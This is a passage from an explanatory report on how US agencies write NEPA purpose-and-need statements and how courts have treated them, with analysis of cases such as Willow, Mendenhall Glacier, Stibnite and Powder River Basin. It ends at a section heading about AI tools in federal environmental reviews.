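An agency may also choose a defensible criterion and then fail to apply it to the alternative it selects. The Ninth Circuit addressed this problem in June 2025 in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bureau of Land Management*, a case about Willow, ConocoPhillips's oil project in the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska. Judge Gleason had thrown out an earlier approval in 2021, partly because BLM had assumed that the company had a right to extract all the oil it could from its leases.

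For its second review, BLM used a screening criterion called full field development. It would not study an option in detail unless the option let the company develop the whole field, without leaving behind oil worth producing. In March 2023, BLM approved the project with three drilling sites instead of the five the company had proposed.

The Ninth Circuit accepted full field development as a criterion but faulted BLM for approving a plan that departed from it without explanation. BLM had dismissed other plans because they would not develop the full field, so it needed to say why the same objection did not apply to this one. The court sent the decision back but did not cancel the approval.

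Suppose an agency requires every option to recover 100 units of oil. It drops two plans that would recover 85 and 75 units, studies the rest, and then approves one that recovers 90. If 100 was a true minimum, the agency should have dropped the approved plan too. If 90 was enough, the actual minimum was below 100, and the 85-unit plan might have met it. In the set model, the agency used *P* to exclude other options and then chose one outside *S(P)*.

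There can be a good explanation for preferring the plan for 90. It might protect a migration route, or let the company drill for the remaining oil later. That advantage is then the real reason for the preference, and the agency should ask whether the plan for 85 shares it. Without an explanation, nobody can tell whether the criterion was a condition of the project or just a convenient way to shorten the list of alternatives.

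A waived criterion is one of the easier warning signs for an outsider to spot, because a reader only has to compare the approved option with the agency's own list of conditions. Disputing the forecast for the Potomac bridge took traffic models, and testing the growth rate for visits to the glacier takes some knowledge of the cruise business. But a waived criterion does not prove bad faith. At Willow, BLM had moved away from the company's plan toward less drilling, as opponents wanted, though some of them wanted much less.

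Challengers sometimes argue more broadly that an agency reasons in a circle when it writes a purpose and then rejects options for failing to meet it. The Ninth Circuit rejected a "circular logic" argument like this in another 2025 case, *North Cascades Conservation Council v. U.S. Forest Service*, about a forest project in Washington State. The court was right because every purpose excludes options that fail to meet it, so accepting the argument would invalidate every review. NEPA also now explicitly requires alternatives to meet the purpose and need. A challenger has to attack a particular condition in the purpose, as Miller did when she argued that growth at the glacier was the Forest Service's own decision.

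### Which criteria survive?

The number of alternatives is a poor guide to how these cases came out. The Forest Service lost the glacier case, where it considered six action alternatives, and won the post-fire case, where it considered only one. The table compares the criteria on two other points.

| Case | Criterion | Where it came from | What the agency did with options that failed it | Ruling |
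|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendenhall Glacier | Room for 2% yearly growth in visits | A forecast of tourism to Juneau | Dismissed a limit on visitors as contrary to the purpose | Rejected |
| Highway 1 at Carmel (1997) | Level of Service C | County policy | Studied several in detail | Upheld |
| Woodrow Wilson Bridge | Capacity for traffic in 2020 | Federal law and traffic studies | Measured how far ten lanes fell short | Upheld |
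| Burned trees in California | Safety | The agency's own priority | Explained why they were inconsistent with the purpose | Upheld |
| Willow | Full field development | BLM's screening of plans for a petroleum reserve | Dropped some, then adopted one without explaining the departure | Criterion accepted, decision faulted |

A legal basis for a condition helps a great deal, as the bridge and the Los Angeles airport show, because Congress has already made the choice. But it isn't essential. Nothing required the Carmel highway to reach level of service C, and Beezer accepted that as a sensible goal for a badly congested road. Evidence can also justify a condition, provided that it supports the condition itself. The Forest Service had evidence that more tourists were coming to Juneau, but not that the glacier should accommodate them all.

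How an agency treats the failed options probably matters more. The highway agencies at Carmel kept those options in the comparison, and the highway agency on the Potomac could say how a narrower bridge would perform. A critic could dispute those figures. The agency at the glacier answered the proposal to limit numbers by pointing to its own purpose statement, which gave a critic nothing to check. The fire case fits this pattern less well because the agency there also relied on the purpose, but the challengers had conceded that the purpose was sound.

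It also matters how the remaining options differ. The seven Potomac designs varied in how they crossed the river, and the glacier plans varied in how many years of growth they covered, but neither set varied on the point opponents cared about most. The bridge plan survived because the highway agency had dealt with that point separately, in its traffic studies. When an agency gives every option the same value for a disputed quantity, such as lanes, visitors or barrels, people can reasonably ask what would happen at a lower value. The highway agency could answer for a ten-lane bridge in terms of queues, accidents and acres, but the Forest Service had no answer for a renovated visitor center with the capacity left at 544,890.

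## Who writes the statement, and what rules bind the writer?

At Mendenhall, the Forest Service wrote the purpose-and-need statement for its own project. When a company or a local government wants federal money or approval, the applicant, a consultant or a state transportation department often writes the first draft, and the federal agency then takes responsibility for the wording. The rules on that wording have changed several times since 2020, mostly over how much weight to give the applicant's goals.

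The purpose-and-need statement, which determines which options count, is typically one or two paragraphs long, according to the Federal Transit Administration's *Purpose and Need* (2019), a guide to federal reviews of transit projects. The full EIS may run to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex.

### Who drafts it

The county with the flooded hospital road would probably have settled on a bypass long before any federal official got involved. Under FDOT's *Project Description and Purpose and Need* (2017), part of the Florida transportation department's manual, staff describe a project during planning, before the environmental study begins. They may later drop alternatives that "do not fully address" the stated purpose, if they document the reason. That standard could exclude a raised road that stayed open in all but the worst floods, because it would only partly meet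 a purpose of year-round access. In *Morton*, however, Leventhal did not let Interior dismiss an option merely because it solved only part of the problem.

Congress has exempted state and metropolitan transportation plans from NEPA, according to *DOT's Procedures for Considering Environmental Impacts* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025). A plan can therefore commit a region to a bypass without any federal comparison of alternatives, and the purpose statement can then cite the plan.

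Under section 139 of Title 23 of the U.S. Code, a state or local government sponsor that receives federal highway or transit money for the project serves as a joint lead agency and may also prepare the environmental document. The federal agency must guide the work, independently evaluate the document, and approve and adopt it before relying on it.

This arrangement dates from 1975, when Congress amended NEPA to let state agencies prepare an EIS for projects funded by federal grants to states, on similar conditions. An appeals court opinion about a Vermont highway, reproduced by Justia, gives one example of this supervision. A federal official spoke two or three times a week with the state official mainly responsible for the EIS, and a federal engineer visited the proposed route.

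Many of the instructions drafters follow come from the states and are written for people with a project to deliver. AASHTO's *Defining the Purpose and Need and Determining the Range of Alternatives* (2021), a handbook from the national association of state highway officials, is mainly for project managers. Colorado's transportation department, CDOT, tells its drafters that the statement cannot predetermine a particular alternative, but adds in a footnote that it may predetermine a direction. For example, CDOT accepts a purpose of increasing a highway's capacity, even if that wording eliminates another kind of option.

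The example shows how easily a solution can be mistaken for a problem. Congestion is a problem, and a bigger highway is one response to it. A new rail line might relieve the congestion, but it would not increase the highway's capacity.

Private applicants usually rely on consultants. For an EIS, CEQ's 1978 regulations required the agency to choose the contractor itself and the contractor to declare that it had no financial or other interest in the outcome. In *Burlington*, the D.C. Circuit found that the FAA had broken both rules but upheld the agency's choice of alternatives. The U.S. Department of Transportation still requires a disclosure statement from contractors that its agencies select, but a contractor may now report an interest instead of having to declare that it has none.

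### What CEQ and Congress have required

CEQ's original rule, the single sentence of section 1502.13 in its 1978 regulations, required every EIS to state briefly the "underlying purpose and need" behind the agency's proposal and its alternatives. It did not mention applicants. The word "underlying" suggests that a drafter should look past a proposed design to the problem behind it, though CEQ did not define the term.

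In its 1981 guidance, known as the Forty Questions, CEQ considered whether an EIS for a permit could leave out alternatives that the applicant was unable to carry out. CEQ answered that the emphasis was on what is reasonable, regardless of what the applicant liked or could do. Reasonable alternatives were those that were technically and economically practical or feasible and made common sense, "rather than simply desirable from the standpoint of the applicant".

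By that standard, water from Rend Lake would have stayed on Marion's list of alternatives no matter how often the city rejected it. But the guidance was about alternatives, so a drafter could get around it by writing the applicant's preference into the purpose. An option Marion disliked could be reasonable under the guidance and still not meet a purpose that called for a single reservoir.

In July 2020 CEQ amended section 1502.13. When an agency's statutory duty was to review an application, the agency now had to base the purpose and need on the applicant's goals and the agency's authority. CEQ also redefined reasonable alternatives so that, where applicable, they had to meet the applicant's goals. The new text left no obvious place for the public's interest in the project unless the agency's own statute provided one.

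The change lasted less than two years. In April 2022 CEQ restored three parts of the 1978 regulations, including the original sentence on purpose and need. It explained that agencies might have read the 2020 wording as an instruction to put an applicant's goals ahead of other factors, such as the public interest. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* also says CEQ removed language that could narrow the scope of agencies' analysis. Agencies could still consider an applicant's goals, but they no longer had to base the purpose on them.

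Congress wrote the requirement into NEPA itself in June 2023. Under 42 U.S.C. § 4336a(d), every environmental document, including both EAs and EISs, must contain a statement that "briefly summarizes the underlying purpose and need for the proposed agency action". Congress kept the word "underlying" but did not specify whose purpose the statement should describe, or who should decide that. The omission matters more now because the same amendments made meeting the purpose and need one of the requirements for an alternative.

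In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order on which CEQ had based its power to bind other agencies. CEQ removed its NEPA regulations that April and confirmed the removal a year after the president's order, in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It had received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made no changes. CEQ reasoned that without the 1977 order it lacked authority to issue binding rules. That reasoning would apply equally to the 1978, 2020 and 2022 versions of the purpose-and-need sentence.

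### What three agencies now require

Each agency now has its own procedures. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (Thomas, Howe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agencies had instructions to use CEQ's 2020 rules as an initial framework. Those rules required an agency to *base* the purpose on the applicant's goals, but three of the main agencies chose a weaker verb, so the goals now *inform* the purpose.

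| Agency | Form of the rule | Weight of the applicant's goals | Who settles the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Corps of Engineers | Regulation | They "must" inform the purpose | The district engineer, using independent judgment |
| Interior | Handbook | They "will" inform it | The responsible official, who need not adopt them |
| Transportation | Department order | They "should" inform it | The lead agency, in consultation with cooperating agencies |

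In *Simmons*, the court relied on the Corps's duty to judge a project's purpose independently, which came from Appendix B to Part 325 of the Corps's regulations. Under Appendix B, the Corps generally focused on the applicant's statement but had to exercise independent judgment in all cases, defining the purpose "from both the applicant's and the public's perspective". In the appendix's example, an applicant might describe its purpose as building a power plant, and the Corps could restate that as meeting the public's need for electricity.

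The Army Corps of Engineers' *Procedures for Implementing NEPA* (2025) replaced Appendix B on July 3, 2025. Under the new section, the Army Corps of Engineers' *Purpose and need* (2025), an applicant may offer its own version of the statement, but the district engineer must still use "independent judgment" when settling the official one. The section no longer mentions the public's perspective or includes the example about the public's need for electricity.

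Half of the old duty survives. The Corps still could not argue, as it did in *Simmons*, that it had to accept the applicant's definition. But someone who wants the Corps to start from the region's need for water can no longer cite a sentence requiring it to consider the public's point of view. The Corps gave no specific reason for this deletion, only a general explanation that it had removed whatever did not fit the 2023 amendments, the president's order and the *Seven County* decision.

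The earlier rule and its wording still apply to applications the Corps received before July 3, 2025. The district engineer may switch to the new rule if the applicant agrees and the Corps has not yet published a notice about the project.

The Corps kept two other examples, which show how the scope of its review changes the purpose statement. If the review covers only a pipe that needs a permit, the suggested purpose is "to obtain cooling water from the river for the electric generating plant". If the review covers the whole plant, the purpose is to supply more electricity to a named area. The broader purpose leaves room to consider other kinds of power plant. The narrower one leaves no room to question the plant, and it specifies the river, which rules out cooling with air or treated wastewater. The Corps's own model of a good statement therefore contains the same kind of condition as the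 single source in *Simmons*.

The choice between the pipe and the plant depends on how much of the project the Corps controls. The 2025 rule added the Corps's legal authority to the factors officials weigh. The Corps regulates work in water and wetlands but not power plants, so the change probably favors the pipe.

Interior's wording on applicants follows the same template, but the department explained it more fully. Some commenters objected that letting an applicant's goals inform the purpose would limit the alternatives. The department replied in its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that officials must consider those goals when defining the purpose but need not adopt them, or exclude otherwise reasonable alternatives because of them. This fits the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the Eagle Mountain landfill, where BLM, an Interior bureau, had adopted three of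 Kaiser's aims as its own.

Interior also said it was only carrying forward a 2008 regulation, but the wording doesn't fully match. Under the 2008 text, bureaus were to consider the needs and goals of the parties "as well as the public interest", while the new clause that commenters objected to mentions only the applicant.

Interior has also rescinded about 80 percent of its NEPA regulations and moved most of them into a handbook, according to the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. It wanted to be able to change policy faster. The guidance on purpose and need is now in the handbook, which Thomas and Howe's article calls nonbinding. The provisions that let applicants prepare documents stayed in the regulations because Interior wanted a "durable framework" for them. Applicants' permission to write the review therefore has stronger legal force than the guidance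 on what the statement of purpose should contain.

At the U.S. Department of Transportation, the lead agency is responsible for the "scope, objectivity, accuracy, and content" of NEPA documents. The department bases the purpose of an environmental assessment on the agency's statutory authority and also considers the applicant's goals.

All three agencies describe their procedures as guidance for their own officials. The Corps, for example, calls its rules procedural and says they create no enforceable rights. A court might still ask why an official had ignored them, but challengers will have a harder time than when CEQ's regulations applied to every agency. The procedures may not last long, since agencies have to update them by June 2027 to match the 2026 permitting law.

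### Who can object before the analysis begins

An objection is most useful early, before an agency has spent a year studying an incomplete list of alternatives. NEPA gives the public one formal chance to comment at that stage, during scoping, when the agency decides what an environmental impact statement (EIS) will cover. The agency publishes a notice of intent, in which it must ask for comments on alternatives, impacts, and relevant information and studies.

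That list does not include the purpose. People can still comment on it, and a good comment about a missing alternative will often amount to a complaint about the purpose. But the statute does not require the notice to include a draft of the purpose-and-need statement, although CEQ's 2020 regulations generally did. For an EA, the statute does not require such a notice.

People used to get a second chance to comment on the purpose statement when the agency published a draft EIS. The Corps and the Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service, no longer have to publish one. If an agency skips the draft and leaves the purpose out of its notice, the public may first read the purpose statement in the final EIS. That is a problem under the 2026 law, because only people who commented in time may sue.

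Other agencies have more access. The lead agency can invite any federal, state, tribal or local body with legal jurisdiction or special expertise to become a cooperating agency, and must consider any analysis or proposal a cooperating agency produces. At the Department of Transportation, the lead agency must also consult cooperating agencies about the purpose, but they do not get a veto.

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews other agencies' environmental statements and refers to CEQ any proposals it finds unsatisfactory. Unless the lead agency involves the EPA earlier, this review comes after the purpose is written and the alternatives are studied, and CEQ can only advise. In the Toledo case, the EPA called the draft inadequate, but the FAA approved the project anyway.

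In May 2003, CEQ sent the Department of Transportation a letter about how far one agency may challenge another's definition of a project's purpose. Mary Peters and Jennifer Dorn, who ran the federal highway and transit agencies, passed its contents on to their staff in *Guidance on "Purpose and Need"* (Peters and Dorn, 2003). CEQ had written that the lead agency has the authority and responsibility to define the purpose, and that other agencies should give its definition "substantial deference" on transportation projects. This deference is a courtesy between agencies, separate from the deference that courts give them.

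Peters and Dorn concluded that another agency should question the purpose only over problems that matter to its own legal responsibilities. Some agreements had required agencies to "concur" in the statement even when they had no decision of their own to make. Staff were to renegotiate or reinterpret these agreements so that such agencies could comment but not demand changes. Adverse comments should not delay the paperwork unless the highway or transit agency thought it needed time to deal with them.

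An agency that issues its own permit is in a stronger position. If a highway crosses wetlands, the Clean Water Act requires the Corps to make its own finding on the project's purpose. If the two agencies disagree, the project may need two studies, so Peters and Dorn urged their staff to work out a purpose that would serve both agencies. They also cautioned against wording "so narrowly drafted that it unreasonably points to a single solution", and told drafters to leave alternatives out of the statement.

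In 2005 Congress required the lead agency on a highway or transit project to offer participating agencies and the public a chance to help define the purpose and need, as early as practicable (section 139(f) of Title 23). The lead agency then writes the statement, which must set out clear objectives. These may come from a transportation plan, a local plan for land use or economic growth, or national policy on matters such as defense. The lead agency must offer the public a similar opportunity when it chooses the range of alternatives.

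A nurse in the county could point out at a meeting that patients need emergency care more than they need a new road. The lead agency would have to give people that chance before it settled the purpose, which is more than NEPA requires. The lead agency could then write "a road to the hospital that stays open all year" and cite the county's transportation plan. The procedure puts the objection on record while the wording is still easy to change, but the lead agency still decides, and the sponsor may be one of the joint leads.

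### Should the sponsor write it?

CEQ's 1978 regulations let an applicant prepare an EA but not an EIS. The 2020 rules let applicants prepare an EIS too. In 2023 Congress required each lead agency to set up procedures that allow a project sponsor to prepare either document under the agency's supervision (42 U.S.C. § 4336a(f)). The agency must "independently evaluate" the document and take responsibility for its contents.

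The best argument for giving sponsors a say in the statement is that they know things an agency does not. Burlington knew how much runway a fully loaded cargo jet needs. A utility knows when its customers use power and which of its plants are wearing out. An official working alone might write a purpose that no workable project could meet, or one so vague that nobody could tell which alternatives belonged in the study.

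Speed is the other argument. Thomas and Howe's article, which favors faster reviews, cites studies that put the average time to complete an EIS at about four years and the median at just under three. Congress now sets a deadline of two years for an EIS and one year for an EA. A sponsor that loses money with every month of delay has good reason to hire enough people to meet the deadline, while an agency with a long queue of applications may not be able to.

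But both arguments apply much better to the technical studies than to the purpose statement. Surveying wetlands and modeling traffic can take years, whereas the purpose statement is a paragraph or two. An agency could ask the sponsor for the facts, write the statement itself, and leave the rest to the sponsor. This would take little time and still draw on the sponsor's knowledge.

The sponsor also has the most to gain from a narrow purpose, since each condition that excludes a competing design makes the sponsor's design easier to defend. A narrow purpose need not be dishonest, because someone who has spent three years planning a reservoir may think of the problem as the lack of a reservoir.

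Congress relied on independent evaluation to deal with this, and how well that works depends largely on when the evaluation happens. An official who receives a finished draft can check its wetland figures against a survey. But if the draft leaves out an alternative, the official has to think of it and then tell a sponsor who has already paid for the studies to redo some of them. The deadline adds pressure. The agency may extend it in consultation with the applicant, but a sponsor can sue over a missed deadline, and the judge will normally order the agency to finish within 90 days.

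The Vermont highway officials avoided some of this by talking every week while the state was still writing. The Army Corps of Engineers' current procedure also starts early. According to the Corps, when an applicant prepares the document, the district engineer works with the applicant to define the purpose and develop alternatives, and can demand better data if the applicant's are inadequate. Early contact lets the engineer question a condition before anyone bases a study on it. It could also lead the engineer to adopt the applicant's view of the problem, since the project's opponents do not take part in those conversations.

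An independent author can remove one conflict of interest, a private party defining the purpose its own application has to meet, but the statement could still be too narrow. The Forest Service had no applicant at Mendenhall and still wrote a purpose that a court found too narrow. Agencies have favorite projects, and state highway departments are often both sponsor and author.

The Corps lets an applicant submit its own statement of purpose and then has the district engineer write the official one, so two versions may exist. Comparing them would help readers see what the engineer changed and which of the applicant's conditions remained. A condition that appeared in both with no reason given would be an obvious one to question. The Corps's section on purpose and need doesn't require the engineer to publish the applicant's version or explain the differences.

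## How strictly do courts review the statement, and how often do challengers win?

Opponents can challenge an unexplained condition in a purpose statement in court, but in *Seven County* the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" in NEPA cases. Agencies have won most of the cases since then, as they did before. They have lost a few over alternatives, mostly when their reasons did not match their own documents.

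### A railway for Utah's oil

The case was about 88 miles of track that would connect the Uinta Basin in Utah to the national rail network, so that waxy crude oil could travel by rail to refineries in Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new rail lines, acknowledged in its EIS that more drilling would follow, but it did not study the effects of the drilling and refining in detail. The D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that it should have, because the Board could reject the railway if the environmental harm outweighed the benefits.

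The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in May 2025, with Justice Gorsuch not taking part. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the Board could leave out the effects of "separate projects" such as oil wells and refineries. The other three, led by Justice Sotomayor, reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board could not have rejected the line because of the oil, since railways must carry whatever lawful freight customers bring them.

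Kavanaugh's instructions on deference apply well beyond railway cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) quotes the main passage, in which he wrote that agencies make "fact-dependent, context-specific, and policy-laden choices" when they assess effects and feasible alternatives. He told courts not to micromanage those choices "so long as they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness". A judge should ask whether the agency's action and its explanation were reasonable.

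The Court did not say when a purpose is too narrow, and did not need to, because the D.C. Circuit had called more oil production the railway's "undisputed purpose". A judge could still read Kavanaugh's passage as covering the choice of purpose, since that choice is a policy decision that sets the breadth of the study. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the majority took a heightened deference that the Court had earlier applied to matters such as scientific predictions and extended it to nearly every NEPA decision, including the choice of alternatives. But Kavanaugh also wrote that the dispute over the railway was "not close", so the case did not test how far deference goes. In the Mendenhall case, Judge Gleason quoted Kavanaugh's instructions and still found the purpose too narrow.

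Courts may also defer less when an agency bases its purpose on a claim about what the law allows, as FERC did for the Indiana pipeline. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts generally owe no deference to an agency's reading of a statute. But Columbia Law School notes that the *Seven County* majority at one point deferred to the Board's view of its own authority when deciding what to study. Lower courts will have to reconcile the two decisions.

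Lower courts have taken the Supreme Court's general message of deference seriously. *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court's NEPA Course Correction* (Babst, 2025) quotes the D.C. Circuit as declaring that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", then adding that at least it should be. The Ninth Circuit, which has often been open to NEPA challenges, remarked that an agency need not "compose the Aeneid", according to O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues. They also report that the Eighth Circuit thought deference had even greater force for an EA than for an EIS, because an EA is supposed to be concise. But a purpose statement in an EA can exclude as many options as one in an EIS.

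### What the counts show

*Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner for the National Association of Environmental Professionals, lists 32 substantive decisions by federal appeals courts in 2025. Agencies won 22, lost three and got a mixed result in six. The statistics exclude the remaining decision because the majority did not rule on NEPA.

That gives agencies a success rate of 71 percent. The paper also gives 81 percent with partial wins included, which matches the arithmetic if each mixed result counts as half a win. Counting each as a full win would give 90 percent. These figures are approximate because the paper's department totals add up to 24 wins instead of 22.

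Agencies won much more often after *Seven County* than before it. They won 11 of the 12 later decisions in the statistics, and the other was the mixed result over the Willow oil project. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 11 wins in the 19 earlier decisions. The Supreme Court's instructions probably explain some of the difference, but the numbers are small and the mix of cases changed. FERC, which won all eight of its cases that year by the paper's count, was the defendant in a third of the later decisions and about a fifth of the earlier ones.

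WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review, covers 44 district and appeals court decisions. (The number looks like 449 on the web page because a footnote mark follows it.) Agencies won more than 80 percent of them. The firm included only decisions that substantively applied *Seven County*, so it left out any decision that went against an agency without mentioning the case.

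Neither count separates disputes about purpose from other NEPA claims. The closest figure is for alternatives, which were at issue in nine of the 2025 appeals. Agencies won on that issue in eight, all except Willow.

Most of those nine cases provide little evidence about purpose. Two concerned how FERC had described the no-action alternative. Others involved removing dams, rounding up wild horses and changing flight routes. That leaves the Indiana pipeline, the burned trees in California, the forest project in Washington State and Willow. In the California case, the challengers had conceded that the purpose was sound. A success rate for purpose claims would therefore rest on three or four appeals. It would also leave out Mendenhall, the clearest recent loss over a purpose, because a district court decided it.

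Lawsuits are also a poor sample of NEPA reviews. Each year the federal government takes more than 100,000 actions subject to NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service. Columbia Law School cites a study by John Ruple and Kayla Race that found one in 450 NEPA decisions between 2001 and 2013 led to litigation. Opponents need money, a lawyer and a reason to think they can win. An agency may also repair a weak review before anyone sues. An 80 percent success rate in court therefore does not mean that 80 percent of purpose statements are sound. The rate also leaves out every narrow purpose that nobody challenged, including some in reviews challenged on other grounds.

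### The purpose nobody disputed at Stibnite

One such purpose came up in Idaho in August 2026. Perpetua Resources wants to reopen the Stibnite mining district to produce gold, silver and antimony, and it also plans to clean up damage from earlier mining. The district is on national forest land at the headwaters of the East Fork South Fork Salmon River. Environmental groups sued after the Forest Service approved the project.

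In *Save the South Fork Salmon v. U.S. Forest Service* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled for the agency on every NEPA claim. The Forest Service had screened proposed alternatives on whether each one met the purpose and need, reduced harm to at least one resource, and was technically and economically feasible. It dropped all eighteen proposals before detailed study, though it did study two access routes to the mine in detail. The court noted that the groups that sued disputed neither the criteria nor how the agency had applied them, so the ruling did not decide whether the purpose was too narrow.

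The purpose did matter to one proposal, a commenter's suggestion to mine only the antimony-rich ore. The Forest Service replied that this would not meet the purpose of economically mining all three metals, and that it was speculative because most of the value was in the gold. The requirement to mine three metals resembles the requirement in Marion to serve two water users from one source. It makes a difference only if a mine focused on antimony could cover its costs, since the test of economic feasibility would otherwise exclude that mine anyway.

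Nobody tested that. In court the groups described the proposal differently and gave it only one paragraph. The judge rejected it because they had not shown that it was feasible, as the Ninth Circuit requires of challengers. In *Simmons*, by contrast, the landowners only had to point to a plausible alternative, and the Corps then had to examine it. A challenger who must prove feasibility may need engineering and cost estimates for a project that the agency never studied.

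The Forest Service gave a much better answer to a proposal to process the ore somewhere else. It estimated that trucks would have to haul about 22,000 tons a day for 15 years, in roughly 550 daily round trips. It also said no commercial mill in the western United States could process the ore economically. An opponent could check the traffic estimate or look for a mill that could do so.

### Slower drilling in Wyoming

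An agency can also lose because its stated purpose is broader than the range of alternatives it studied. In February 2026, Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against BLM for that reason in *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior*, a case about oil and gas drilling in Converse County, Wyoming. Energy companies had proposed 5,000 wells over ten years. BLM studied three options: the companies' plan, the same number of wells with more measures to limit damage, and no new drilling. It approved the companies' plan in December 2020.

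Commenters had asked BLM to consider drilling fewer wells each year, which could reduce air pollution. BLM declined, partly because it considered a limit on wells inconsistent with the purpose of its action. But BLM had said in its purpose-and-need statement that it would decide whether to approve, modify or reject the proposal, and would minimize environmental harm where possible. Slower drilling was one way to modify the proposal. In court, the companies defended BLM's reason, but BLM's lawyers did not. Chutkan wrote that it failed "even under a deferential review for reasonableness".

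In the set model, slower drilling was in *S(P)*, but BLM left it out of the study. At Willow, BLM approved a plan outside *S(P)*. A judge could find either error by comparing the agency's decision with its own words, without deciding how broad the purpose should have been.

Chutkan also rejected BLM's other reasons. BLM said it lacked authority to slow drilling under existing leases, but she read the leasing law as giving it discretion over timing and pace. BLM also said it could not impose a limit on about a third of the area, and she replied that it could still impose one on the other two-thirds. BLM's lawyers argued that drilling on state and private land might cancel out the benefit, which is a sensible point, but BLM had not made it in the EIS.

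She also faulted BLM's treatment of greenhouse gases. BLM had explained why companies could not eliminate net carbon emissions or entirely stop burning off and releasing gas, but it had not considered partial measures that commenters proposed, such as better leak detection. Chutkan cited *Morton*'s discussion of partial solutions.

The opinion does not mention *Seven County*, so it would not be in WilmerHale's count. The Petroleum Association of Wyoming (2026) complained that the ruling ignored the Supreme Court. A court that applied *Seven County* might have accepted BLM's brief treatment of greenhouse gases as a judgment about how much detail to include. The finding about purpose seems less likely to have changed, because an explanation that contradicts the statement it relies on is hard to call reasonable.

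Decisions like this one could also encourage narrower statements. If BLM had written that the purpose was to develop the field at the pace the companies proposed, slower drilling would not have met it. Opponents would have had to argue that the purpose itself was unreasonable, a harder argument to win. Checking an agency's decision against its stated purpose works best when that purpose is fairly broad.

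### What happens after a challenger wins

A court that finds a flaw in a review has been able to declare the decision unlawful, return it to the agency, cancel it (vacatur) or, less often, issue an injunction to stop work. Vacatur was the ordinary remedy. Judges who considered leaving an approval in place usually weighed how serious the error was, and how likely the agency was to justify the same decision, against the disruption that cancelling it would cause.

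In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court said that a flaw in an EIS does not necessarily require a court to vacate the approval. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* describes two readings of this. It could be a harmless-error rule, under which an agency doesn't have to fix a mistake that made no difference to its decision, or an endorsement of sending the review back to the agency while leaving the approval in force.

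A harmless-error rule is hard to apply to a missing alternative. An agency that used the wrong groundwater figure can put in the right one and see whether the result changes, but if it never studied a second water source, nobody knows whether the official would have preferred it. Judge Chutkan vacated the approval partly because BLM could reasonably change course after studying slower drilling.

Most courts have been more reluctant to vacate. Danko and colleagues found three appeals about remedies in 2025, and none ended in vacatur. One was the Texas gas terminal case, in which the D.C. Circuit did not want to disrupt the project. In a case against the FAA, a concurring judge warned that vacating the agency's action immediately would leave the winning side with less protection than if it had never sued.

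Even the vacatur in Wyoming had limited effects. Chutkan vacated the EIS and the overall approval but left existing drilling permits in place. Between August and October 2025, BLM had also approved 255 permits through separate reviews. Chutkan refused to let the challengers add those permits to the case, so they would have to file another lawsuit to contest them. The Petroleum Association predicted that drilling would continue through other permits.

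The December 2026 permitting law bars courts from vacating an approval because of a flawed NEPA review. A successful challenge to the purpose statement is therefore less useful to the challenger, because construction can go ahead and change the comparison of alternatives that the challenger wanted.

Suppose the bypass to the county hospital costs $30 million and raising the old road would cost $20 million. The county spends $15 million on the bypass before a judge rules that the agency should have studied the raised road. Finishing the bypass now costs another $15 million, so the raised road has gone from $10 million cheaper to $5 million more expensive. If the builders have already filled the wetland, choosing the raised road would no longer save it either. After a new study, the agency might honestly choose the bypass even if it should have chosen the raised road originally.

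### Should judges look harder?

The main argument for stricter review is that deference lets the party that wants a project set the criteria the project has to meet. Kavanaugh justified deference by saying that agencies know more than judges about which facts matter. That is a good reason to trust an agency's model of traffic or groundwater, but a weaker reason to accept a condition that the agency took from an applicant without using its own expertise to examine it. Deference to the rest of the study can then protect the condition too, since a careful comparison of the options that meet it will look reasonable.

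Opponents of stricter review reply, as Thomas did in *Burlington*, that judges have no neutral way to choose how broad a purpose should be. A judge who prefers a broader purpose may simply prefer a different project, while an agency at least answers to an elected president and works under a statute.

They also point to delay. Attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation argue in the Cato Supreme Court Review that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a "powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". In *Simmons*, the court cancelled the permit eight years after Marion applied for it. The Wyoming companies submitted their plan in 2013 and lost the overall approval in 2026.

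But lawsuits account for only part of that time. BLM took seven years to approve the Wyoming plan before anyone sued. Perpetua submitted its first plan for Stibnite in 2016 and got final approval in January 2025, and the district court case took another 18 months. The courts may still have caused some of the earlier delay, because an agency that fears losing will write a longer review. The success rates and the low number of lawsuits don't measure how much time agencies spend on such precautions.

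Two older proposals would give judges something more definite to ask. Kirsch and Rippy proposed closer review of the need, which would be hard to reconcile with *Seven County* if it meant less deference on that point. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, the Maine judge in effect asked whether the project would work without the disputed condition. That question fits better with the duty to explain a decision reasonably, and a judge can ask it without writing a new purpose.

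If a court applied the Maine test to Stibnite, the Forest Service would have to explain why the mine had to produce all three metals. Cost figures showing that a mine focused on antimony would fail might be enough. To keep the burden small, a court could require an explanation only when a commenter has named an option that meets the rest of the purpose. Agencies would then not have to defend every word of the statement or invent alternatives nobody had proposed.

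It is harder to say what counts as an adequate explanation. In the Toledo case, the FAA could point to the airline's own letter, and the majority upheld the study without requiring the agency to check the letter. Columbia Law School argues that courts should still step in when an agency has missed something major or appears to have acted in bad faith. Failing to investigate a plausible alternative could count as missing something major. But a judge who takes *Seven County* as a signal to stop probing might accept the airline's letter, in which case the new test would add little to the old one.

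## What do AI tools already write in federal environmental reviews?

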